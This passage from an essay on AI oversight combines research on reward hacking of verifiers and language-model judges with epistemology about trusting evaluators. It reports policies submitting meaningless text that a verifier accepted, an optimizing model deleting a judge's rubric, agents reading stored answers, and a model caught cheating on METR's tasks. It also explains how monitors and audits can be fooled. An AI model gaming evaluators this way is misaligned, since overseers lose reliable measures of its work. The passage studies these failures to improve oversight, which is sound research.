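The researchers fine-tuned one of these small models to make it a better verifier. On a fixed set of difficult cases, the share of its approvals that were right rose from 68% to 73%, and the share of right answers that it approved rose from 49% to 62%. But after about 450 rounds of training a policy against it, the reward suddenly rose while correctness, as judged by GPT-4o, fell steeply, because the policy had learned to submit meaningless text that the verifier accepted. Even at its best, the policy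 averaged 55.6% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for a policy trained with the original, less accurate verifier.

Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of misleading answer on a range of verifiers. Fine-tuning had made their own verifier easier to fool with some of these answers. The success rate of one kind rose from 21.7% to 35.0%.

The original verifier was also easy to fool, although the policy never exploited it. The researchers suspect that the policy was too weak to discover how. If so, the verifier's good record in training depended partly on the policy, much as Fred's beliefs about green frogs depended on which frogs lived nearby.

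Accurate verifiers are sometimes also hard to exploit. On the difficult cases, 90% of the answers that another verifier, xVerify-3B, approved were right, and it approved 78% of the right answers. It accepted hardly any of the misleading answers. When the researchers trained a policy against it, the reward stayed within 0.4 percentage points of GPT-4o's assessment throughout. xVerify-3B gives its verdict at once, whereas the fine-tuned verifier first writes out its reasoning, which Huang and colleagues think a misleading answer can steer. That explanation is plausible, but one successful training run can't show whether xVerify-3B's design or its training data made it resistant.

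On the basing view, this is a reason not to judge a verifier by how thorough it seems. A page of argument before a verdict may rest on something the policy introduced, even if it makes the verdict look better based than a bare "correct".

### Exploits outside controlled training

Optimization pressure can come from rewriting a model's instructions, without changing its parameters. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of work with systems in which one language model rewrites another's instructions and a program keeps the version that scores best. The systems reviewed contracts, checked legal compliance and rated code quality.

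In an early prototype, a model optimized a judge that rated codebases from 1 to 5. The judge's ratings initially differed from the reference ratings by 0.96 points on average. The model replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without any ratings, and the program that read its output filled in a 3 for each missing one. Since the original judge had given too many 4s and 5s, a constant 3 was closer to the human average. The measured error fell to 0.92, so the selection rule kept the new instructions, even though the ratings no longer depended on the codebase.

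Other scores rose for equally bad reasons. In a contract suite of 47 cases, agents passed 68.1% without file access and 100% with it, because they found stored answers. In another suite, the optimizing model made explanations imitate the judge's preferred wording, which raised their pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at identifying defects. Elsewhere, a faulty import had labelled contracts as compliant when they lacked required tax clauses, so the optimizing model deleted the correct tax rules from the agent's instructions.

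Only in the preferred-wording case did the judge clearly base its verdicts on the wrong thing. Deleting the rubric worked because of an error-handling rule that nobody had considered part of the evaluator. An overseer who tests only the judge would miss that kind of flaw, however carefully she examines the basis for its verdicts.

Wahi also tried to fix a judge by rewriting its rubric. Four rounds of changes did not make it agree more often with the reference ratings. Asking the judge to give its reasons before the rating instead of after it then raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. Wahi measured agreement on a fixed set of codebases, and a change that improves agreement there may still give a policy more to exploit, so this result does not necessarily contradict Huang and colleagues' suspicion of written reasoning.

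Wahi's remedy is to treat the judge's verdict as advisory. Agents run in isolated environments that contain no stored answers, and the models that propose changes cannot apply them. A separate model reviews each proposal, but simple mechanical checks can overrule its approval. The system also hides some test cases from the models and plants a case that an agent can pass only by cheating, so a perfect score prompts an investigation.

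Over roughly fifty rounds, these safeguards logged 13 rejections or reversals. In six, the reviewing model had approved a change that then lowered measured performance, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. Two others happened only because the instructions allowed more examples than the mechanical checks did. The total also includes the deleted rubric, although according to the paper only a human audit caught it. Wahi acknowledges that the safeguards can miss exploits nobody anticipated, and that a proposing model allowed three revisions can learn what the reviewer will accept.

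The study has a single author, and outsiders cannot inspect the systems. Its suites contain 9 to 100 cases, nearly all the figures come from single runs, and all the models belong to one family. A model also supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54 codebases. The study is good evidence that such failures occur in ordinary use, but it provides little evidence of how common they are.

Exploits can also distort measurements that aren't used for training. In June, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids, and it detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in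 the same way.

METR's estimate was about 11.3 hours if it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Even the 11.3-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, and METR considers none of the figures robust. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

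The estimate of more than 270 hours relies only on the automatic pass marks. The lower estimate corrects for the cheating METR detected, but any undetected cheating would still count as success.

### Separating the basis from the pattern of errors

If two evaluators gave the same verdict on every output a policy could produce, training against either would have the same effect, whatever the basis for their verdicts, because the policy receives only the reward. The basis can therefore affect training only through verdicts on outputs that nobody has tested. An experiment would have to test whether knowing the basis helps an overseer who already knows the evaluator's errors predict the result of training.

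*Wrong the Same Way* reports an experiment that comes close. It holds the checker's false-positive rate fixed and varies how many problems share the same accepted wrong answer. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart, which is strong evidence that the pattern of errors matters independently of their rate. But the checker approves every right answer because the answer is right, as do the checkers that Egashira and colleagues built to accept wrong answers containing a certain word or phrase. These experiments add false approvals to an otherwise well-founded evaluator, so they don't test one whose correct approvals are lucky.

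Researchers could build such an evaluator for the same arithmetic problems. They would first teach a model to include a certain phrase in nearly all of its right answers and few of its wrong ones, then train copies of it against two evaluators. One would approve any answer that contains the phrase, without doing the sum. The other would do the sum and approve every right answer, but would also approve wrong answers that contain the phrase.

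The two evaluators would approve the same wrong answers. They would differ only on right answers without the phrase, which would hardly occur at the start, so they would score almost equally on an accuracy test before training. If only false approvals harm training, both copies should level off at about the same accuracy. If it also matters why the evaluator approves right answers, the copy that trains against the phrase-reading evaluator should end up less accurate, because that evaluator never rewards an answer simply for being right. The researchers would need to repeat the comparison with several phrases and many runs, since a single run can collapse or recover by chance.

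## Whether an overseer can tell a lucky verdict from a well-based one

In the proposed experiment, the researchers would build both evaluators themselves, so they would know which one reads the phrase and which one does the sum. An overseer who hires a reviewer or downloads a judge sees only its verdicts, and a correct verdict looks the same whether it rests on the code or on the comments. If she can't tell the two apart, it is unclear how the distinction helps her.

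### When accepted errors take over

Moya and colleagues consider an overseer who sees everything about training except whether the approved outputs are good. They first ask when training increases q, the share of approvals that are accepted errors. They sort outputs into correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, a vector s gives the direction in which a change to the policy's parameters would raise the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. The share q grows exactly when

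(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term is leakage, which favours errors when positive and opposes them when negative. The second term is hack bias, the tendency of accepted errors to reinforce themselves, and it is never negative. In the simplest case, a policy chooses among three outputs, one from each group, and adjusts a separate score for each. Then q grows whenever the accepted error is already more probable than the correct output.

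In one simulation, every run began with the evaluator approving two thirds of outputs and with q at 30%, which made the hack bias 1.2. The researchers changed only the features of the rejected outputs, which set the initial leakage at +1, −1 or −3. With +1, correctness rose briefly and then fell. With −1, it rose for longer before falling, and with −3 it rose throughout. Even an overseer who knew the exact share of errors at the start could not have predicted from it whether correctness would keep rising or eventually fall.

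### What the training record leaves open

Suppose the overseer keeps a complete record of training, with every task, output and verdict, and the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients at every step. Moya and colleagues prove three limits on any method that uses only this record:

1. It cannot reliably detect whether the evaluator has approved any errors.
2. Even if the overseer knows that there are errors, it cannot guarantee to identify them. For any approved output, there is a possible pattern of correct and incorrect outputs on which the method mislabels that output at least half the time.
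3. It cannot guarantee to reduce accepted errors without also losing correct outputs.

To see why the first limit holds, imagine two training runs with the same starting policy, tasks, evaluator and random choices. In the first run every approved output is correct, and in the second some are errors. Both policies produce the same first output, and the evaluator gives it the same verdict because its rule doesn't depend on which outputs are correct. Training therefore makes the same update in both runs, and every later step matches too, so the two records are identical. Any method based on these records must raise an alarm in both runs or in neither, so it is wrong about one. If the method involves chance, it is as likely to raise a false alarm in the first run as a true one in the second.

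The proofs of the other two limits start with a pattern on which some approved outputs are correct and others wrong, then swap those labels. The record again stays the same, but any update that removes errors under the first labelling removes correct outputs under the second.

These results also apply to the common precaution of penalizing a policy for moving away from its starting point. The penalty limits how much the error rate can change, whether the change is an improvement or not. In one of the paper's examples, the policy already favours the correct output more strongly than an earlier version did, so a penalty that restores the earlier, weaker preference brings errors back.

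The growth condition assumes that the evaluator and the mix of tasks stay fixed, that the evaluator never rejects a correct output, and that training follows the exact gradient in tiny steps. The comment-reading reviewer violated the second assumption in the original test by rejecting six good patches that had no comments, but she satisfied it once every patch had comments. The three limits hold without that assumption, because wrongful rejections only add to the possibilities consistent with the record.

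The limits rule out only a guarantee that would hold for every conceivable pattern of correctness, including one on which sorting functions that lose half the list are correct. An overseer who knows what sorting is can read the outputs in the record and dismiss that pattern, and Moya and colleagues agree that such knowledge can break the deadlock. But she can't get that knowledge from the verdicts, and she may not have it for a research report on a question that people judge badly.

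Suppose one evaluator judges outputs by a cue and another judges them by their content, and the two agree on every output that a policy produces in training. Their records will be identical, so an overseer can't tell from a record which evaluator produced it. Adding the true label of every output wouldn't help, because a lucky approval is also correct. The overseer has to find out how the evaluator would judge outputs that the policy did not produce.

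### Using audits to correct training

An audit reveals whether an approved output is really good. Moya and colleagues use audits to correct the policy during training. At each step, they use the audited errors to estimate which parameter change would make errors more common, remove the part of that change that would affect the approval rate, and move the policy in the direction opposite to what remains. The evaluator approves every correct output, so each approved output is either correct or an accepted error. A correction that leaves the approval rate unchanged must therefore shift any probability it takes from accepted errors to correct outputs.

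They prove that errors fall and correct outputs rise if the audits cover every error the policy makes and the correction outweighs the pull of the evaluator's reward. Under some further conditions, q after time t is at most

e^(−λκt) q₀ + (D/4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt)),

where q₀ is the initial share, λ is the strength of the correction, κ measures how effectively it acts on the policy, and D is an upper limit on the pressure towards errors. The effect of the initial errors dies away, but if the pressure persists, the guarantee still allows a remainder of up to D/4λκ. A stronger correction makes the remainder smaller without eliminating it.

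To test the method, the researchers trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a lookup table. The evaluator checked only the last pair. Every prompt contained a hint in which only the last pair was right, so the model could win approval by copying it. They first showed the model examples of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning. The results table gives averages over five runs.

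| Training | Answers approved | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Evaluator's reward only | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| With correction, auditing every approval | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| With correction, auditing a quarter of approvals | 99.5% | 95.2% |

An overseer who watched only the approval rate could not have told the worst of these policies from the best. Auditing a quarter of approvals took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. When the researchers audited a quarter of approvals, a simpler correction that did not protect the approval rate ended with 96.1% of answers correct, slightly ahead of the refined version, which was better only early in training.

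The experiment favours audits because it has one obvious exploit, which the model had already learned, and an auditor that never makes a mistake. In the simulations, errors stayed common when the researchers audited only a small, fixed part of the possible outputs. Random audits avoid this as long as every approved output has some chance of being audited, but if that chance is small, the estimates become noisy and a single correction may go in the wrong direction. The theory doesn't cover an auditor who makes systematic mistakes.

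### Differences the evaluator cannot see

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, looks for the limit in the evaluator instead of the record. He describes an evaluator by how it groups its inputs, where two inputs share a group if the evaluator cannot tell them apart. Whatever the evaluator computes from an input, including its verdict, must be the same for every input in the group.

In his example, a judge grades worked solutions. The reasoning in each is either valid or flawed, and the final answer is a digit from 0 to 9, which makes 20 possible solutions. A judge that reads only the final answer sorts them into ten groups, each with one valid and one flawed solution. It must give both solutions in a group the same verdict, however long its rubric is. If a good solution needs valid reasoning, all of the judge's correct approvals are lucky.

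A second judge that reads only the reasoning sorts the solutions into just two groups, but together the two judges can distinguish all 20. Mahran proves that adding a monitor increases what a set of monitors can distinguish if and only if the new monitor separates some pair of inputs that none of the others separates. Ten copies of the same judge can distinguish no more than one copy can, though averaging their votes may reduce random errors.

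Moya and colleagues show that the overseer needs information from outside the record. She can use Mahran's criterion before training starts to identify which additional evaluator could supply it. The criterion favours evaluators that differ in what they can detect over ones that are merely more capable. An overseer can't rely on an evaluator to report its own blind spots, because it would give the same report for any two inputs it can't distinguish.

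Mahran's main result is that tests of what an AI system can do can show that it draws a distinction but cannot show that it doesn't, because a system that draws the distinction can answer as though it did not. This asymmetry helps an overseer who is testing a code reviewer, since she wants to show that the reviewer does respond to the difference between working and broken code. If the reviewer approves a working patch and consistently rejects a broken one that has the same comments, she has shown that it responds to the difference for that pair.

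However, the account explains little about an evaluator that receives the relevant information and ignores it, such as the comment-reading reviewer, who has the code in front of her. Mahran acknowledges that any system able to copy its input counts as distinguishing that input from every other, however little it understands. By that standard, many language-model judges have no blind spots in the text they receive, and their wrong verdicts are failures of competence. The limit is therefore most useful where information never reaches the evaluator, as with the judge that reads only final answers. It doesn't explain the judges that Mukherjee and Sitaram examined, whose activations contained information about quality that their verdicts didn't reflect.

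### Knowledge that nobody can demonstrate

Philosophers disagree about whether a person must be able to see what makes her belief trustworthy. Internalists about knowledge think it requires a condition internal to the thinker, such as having sufficiently good reasons available to reflection, and externalists deny this (*Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Reliabilism is an externalist theory. Alston (1998), in *The distinction applied to knowledge*, classes Nozick's tracking conditions as another, one that defines knowledge without using justification.

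Suppose that in the first of the two training runs with identical records, the evaluator approves patches because they work, while in the second, some of its approvals are errors. An externalist can say that the first evaluator's approvals are knowledge, and perhaps that an overseer who trusts them also knows the patches are good, even though she could not demonstrate it. An internalist will reply that the two overseers have the same grounds, so neither is better justified in trusting her evaluator.

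This is a mild version of an old objection to externalism, in which a demon deceives people by giving them the same experiences as everyone else. Vahid (2017), in *Internalism and externalism in epistemology*, reports that many philosophers share the intuition that the demon's victims are as justified as people in normal circumstances, and that externalists have found this hard to explain. But externalism explains well why justified beliefs are likely to be true. Vahid says that both sides have made so many compromises that accepting more than one kind of justification is now a serious option.

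Laurence BonJour's best-known case against externalism involves Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no reason to think he is one. One day Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York, and he is right. His belief seems irrational to BonJour. An overseer who trusted an excellent but untested evaluator would be in the same position.

An earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes internalism as the view that a person has, or can have, access to the basis of what she knows. The judges whose verdicts changed with the labels would often fail this test, since they seldom mentioned the labels in their explanations.

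For oversight, it makes sense to accept both kinds of justification because they apply to different questions. Whether training improves the assistant depends on how the evaluator actually judges, not on the overseer's reasons for trusting it. A lucky verdict is a problem for her even if she never discovers that it was lucky. But she has to choose an evaluator and decide whether to start the training based on what she can find out beforehand.

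### Learning that the policy trained on one's verdicts

Suppose a reviewer has approved patches for months with few mistakes, then learns that the developers have been training the assistant on her approvals. Should she trust her next approval less?

Philosophers call information that takes away a person's justification for a belief a defeater. John Pollock distinguished two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false, while an undercutting defeater removes the support that the person's reasons gave it. Suppose you believe a wall is red because it looks red, and then learn that a red lamp is shining on it. The wall's appearance is no longer a good reason for your belief, though you have no evidence that the wall is another colour. If the news about training is a defeater, it is an undercutting one.

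The best argument that optimization pressure defeats an overseer's warrant for her verdicts is that her good record comes from reviewing an assistant that had not yet trained on them. Since then, training has favoured whatever she approves, including any errors she can't see. She would find nothing wrong with a patch that contained such errors, so finding nothing wrong with the next patch is weaker evidence that it is correct than it used to be. Reflecting on how carefully she reads won't help, because she would feel equally careful if she were missing something.

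But training on a reviewer's approvals can also make good work more common, as it did with the content evaluator. A teacher still has her reasons for trusting an exam after her students prepare for it. Some externalists would add that if the reviewer's approval rests on the code and could not easily have been wrong, learning about the training changes neither fact. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio has argued that people in similar situations can keep their knowledge, although it is unreasonable of them to go on believing. Other externalists accept that such information can be a defeater, and Goldman's condition about neglected evidence lets a reliabilist do so.

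An overseer who doesn't know what her evaluator's verdicts rest on can settle much of this with arithmetic. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to have the cue evaluator or the content evaluator. Before training, 93.1% of approvals are right in either case. After training, the cue evaluator approves all of 100 patches and is right about 30, while the content evaluator approves 82 and is right about 81. Pooling the two possibilities gives 111 correct approvals out of 182, or 61%. Learning about the training should therefore lower her confidence in an approval from 93% to 61%, though she has learned nothing about any particular patch. But if she was already more than about 93% sure that she had the content evaluator, learning about the training should raise her confidence.

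So whether the news defeats her warrant depends on how sure she is of the basis. The distinction is useful in practice even when lucky and well-based verdicts look alike, because evidence about the basis changes how much she should trust the evaluator after training.

### What swap tests and audits can establish

An overseer can get such evidence by resubmitting a good patch with one line broken. A single rejection rules out the cue evaluator, which looks only at the comments. Two approvals in a row multiply the odds of the cue evaluator over the content evaluator by 100, because the content evaluator errs only one time in ten.

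This test takes little effort, but it works only for cues that the overseer has thought of. She must also produce an output that she knows is bad. That is easy when the output is code, but to test a judge of research reports, she would have to plant a mistake that she understands, and such mistakes are probably easier to notice than the ones she is worried about.

Random audits don't require the overseer to guess the cue, and they examine outputs that the policy actually produces. But they require large samples when errors are rare. If 2% of approvals are errors, auditing 50 approvals gives her a 64% chance of finding at least one error. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%, she needs 149 audits without an error, and for a rate below 0.1% she needs about 3,000. Planted cases that only a cheating agent can pass, like Wahi's, complement audits because they test directly for exploitation.

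### When the auditor may also be lucky

An auditor's verdicts have a basis too. Suppose the auditor judges a patch by running the tests that come with it. This has worked well because the assistant has always written its tests honestly. If the developers use the audits in training, the assistant can learn to write tests that pass on broken code. The evaluator and the auditor then amount to a single evaluator that checks more things, so the proof about training records also applies to the outputs that both approve.

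Mahran describes the resulting regress. To certify that an evaluator can draw all the distinctions that matter, people would need a sharper evaluator, whose own adequacy would then be in question. If the number of possible inputs is finite, a chain of ever sharper evaluators must end somewhere, but nobody will have certified the last one. He adds that this casts doubt only on people's ability to establish the facts, not on the facts.

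An externalist can answer that the chain only has to end in an auditor who is in fact reliable. This may be true, but it doesn't help an overseer decide which auditor is reliable.

A better answer is that an auditor can help without being better overall than the others. By Mahran's criterion, a new auditor is useful if it can distinguish one pair of outputs that the others treat as the same, even if it is worse at everything else. A program that runs a sorting function on thousands of lists, without analyzing the code, can find a fault with repeated numbers that an expert reader missed. The expert may in turn notice that the function deletes a file. An error survives only if both miss it. If each misses 10% of bad patches and their mistakes are independent, 1% get past both. If they miss the same patches, 10% do.

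Training can undo this advantage. The only errors that still earn approval are the few that both auditors miss, so a policy that can produce them will do so more often. Measuring the auditors' independence on an untrained policy may then be as misleading as the original measurement of the evaluator's accuracy.

The overseer can avoid adding to this pressure by keeping one auditor's results out of training. Training will then not adapt the policy to that auditor, except where the auditor shares the evaluator's blind spots. But she can then use the audits only to detect errors, not to correct the policy in the way Moya and colleagues propose. And if the developers respond to a failed audit by discarding the policy and training another until one passes, they are still selecting for whatever the auditor misses.

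### Whether oversight needs knowledge

Some philosophers would say that the overseer needs only verdicts that are good enough to act on, not knowledge. Suppose that using a good patch gains 1 unit and using a bad one loses L units. If 93.1% of approvals are right, the odds that an approved patch is good are 13.5 to 1, so she should use it as long as L is below 13.5, whether or not the evaluator was lucky. If she demanded knowledge, she might reject an evaluator that would have led to fewer bad patches.

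Enoch, Spectre and Fisher made the same point about courts. They return to what they call knowledge-fetishism in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* and note that it doesn't directly apply when the law itself uses concepts such as knowledge. Enoch and Spectre are also suspicious of the value of safety, and doubt more generally that epistemology should determine legal policy.

Their alternative reason for distrusting statistics is that verdicts based on statistics give people no reason to behave well. *Statistical evidence and incentives in the law* claims that their discussion of incentives goes wrong in important ways, and that in some cases incentives give a good argument for relying on statistics. Something similar is possible in training. A developer could reward an assistant according to the share of good patches that audits find in a sample from each batch. The audits would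 give only statistical evidence about most of the patches, but the assistant would still get more reward by writing better ones.

The best argument for requiring knowledge starts with the two evaluators. The 93.1% figure was accurate for both, but only one stayed reliable during training. At some point the overseer has to stop checking and rely on the evaluator. A good average over past cases doesn't entitle her to do that, because it doesn't show whether the evaluator will be right about the next ones. Vandenburgh likewise ties trust in an algorithm to knowledge. Other people will also act on her approval without being able to check it, so she needs to be a good informant as well as make decisions that turn out well.

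Defenders of "good enough" can reply that she should use a better probability that allows for the effects of training and for her doubts about the verdicts' basis. In the example, that probability was 61%, so she should use an approved patch only if L is below about 1.6. This is a strong reply, but it brings the two positions much closer in practice, because she can't calculate such a probability without investigating what the verdicts are based on.

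They still differ about cues that nobody has thought of, for which she has no figures to put into the calculation. For ordinary patches, it seems reasonable to make a rough estimate and go ahead, since she can audit the results and withdraw a bad patch. With the safety assessments that Bowkis and colleagues discuss, she might discover a bad estimate only after deployment, so it is most reasonable there to demand more than a good average.
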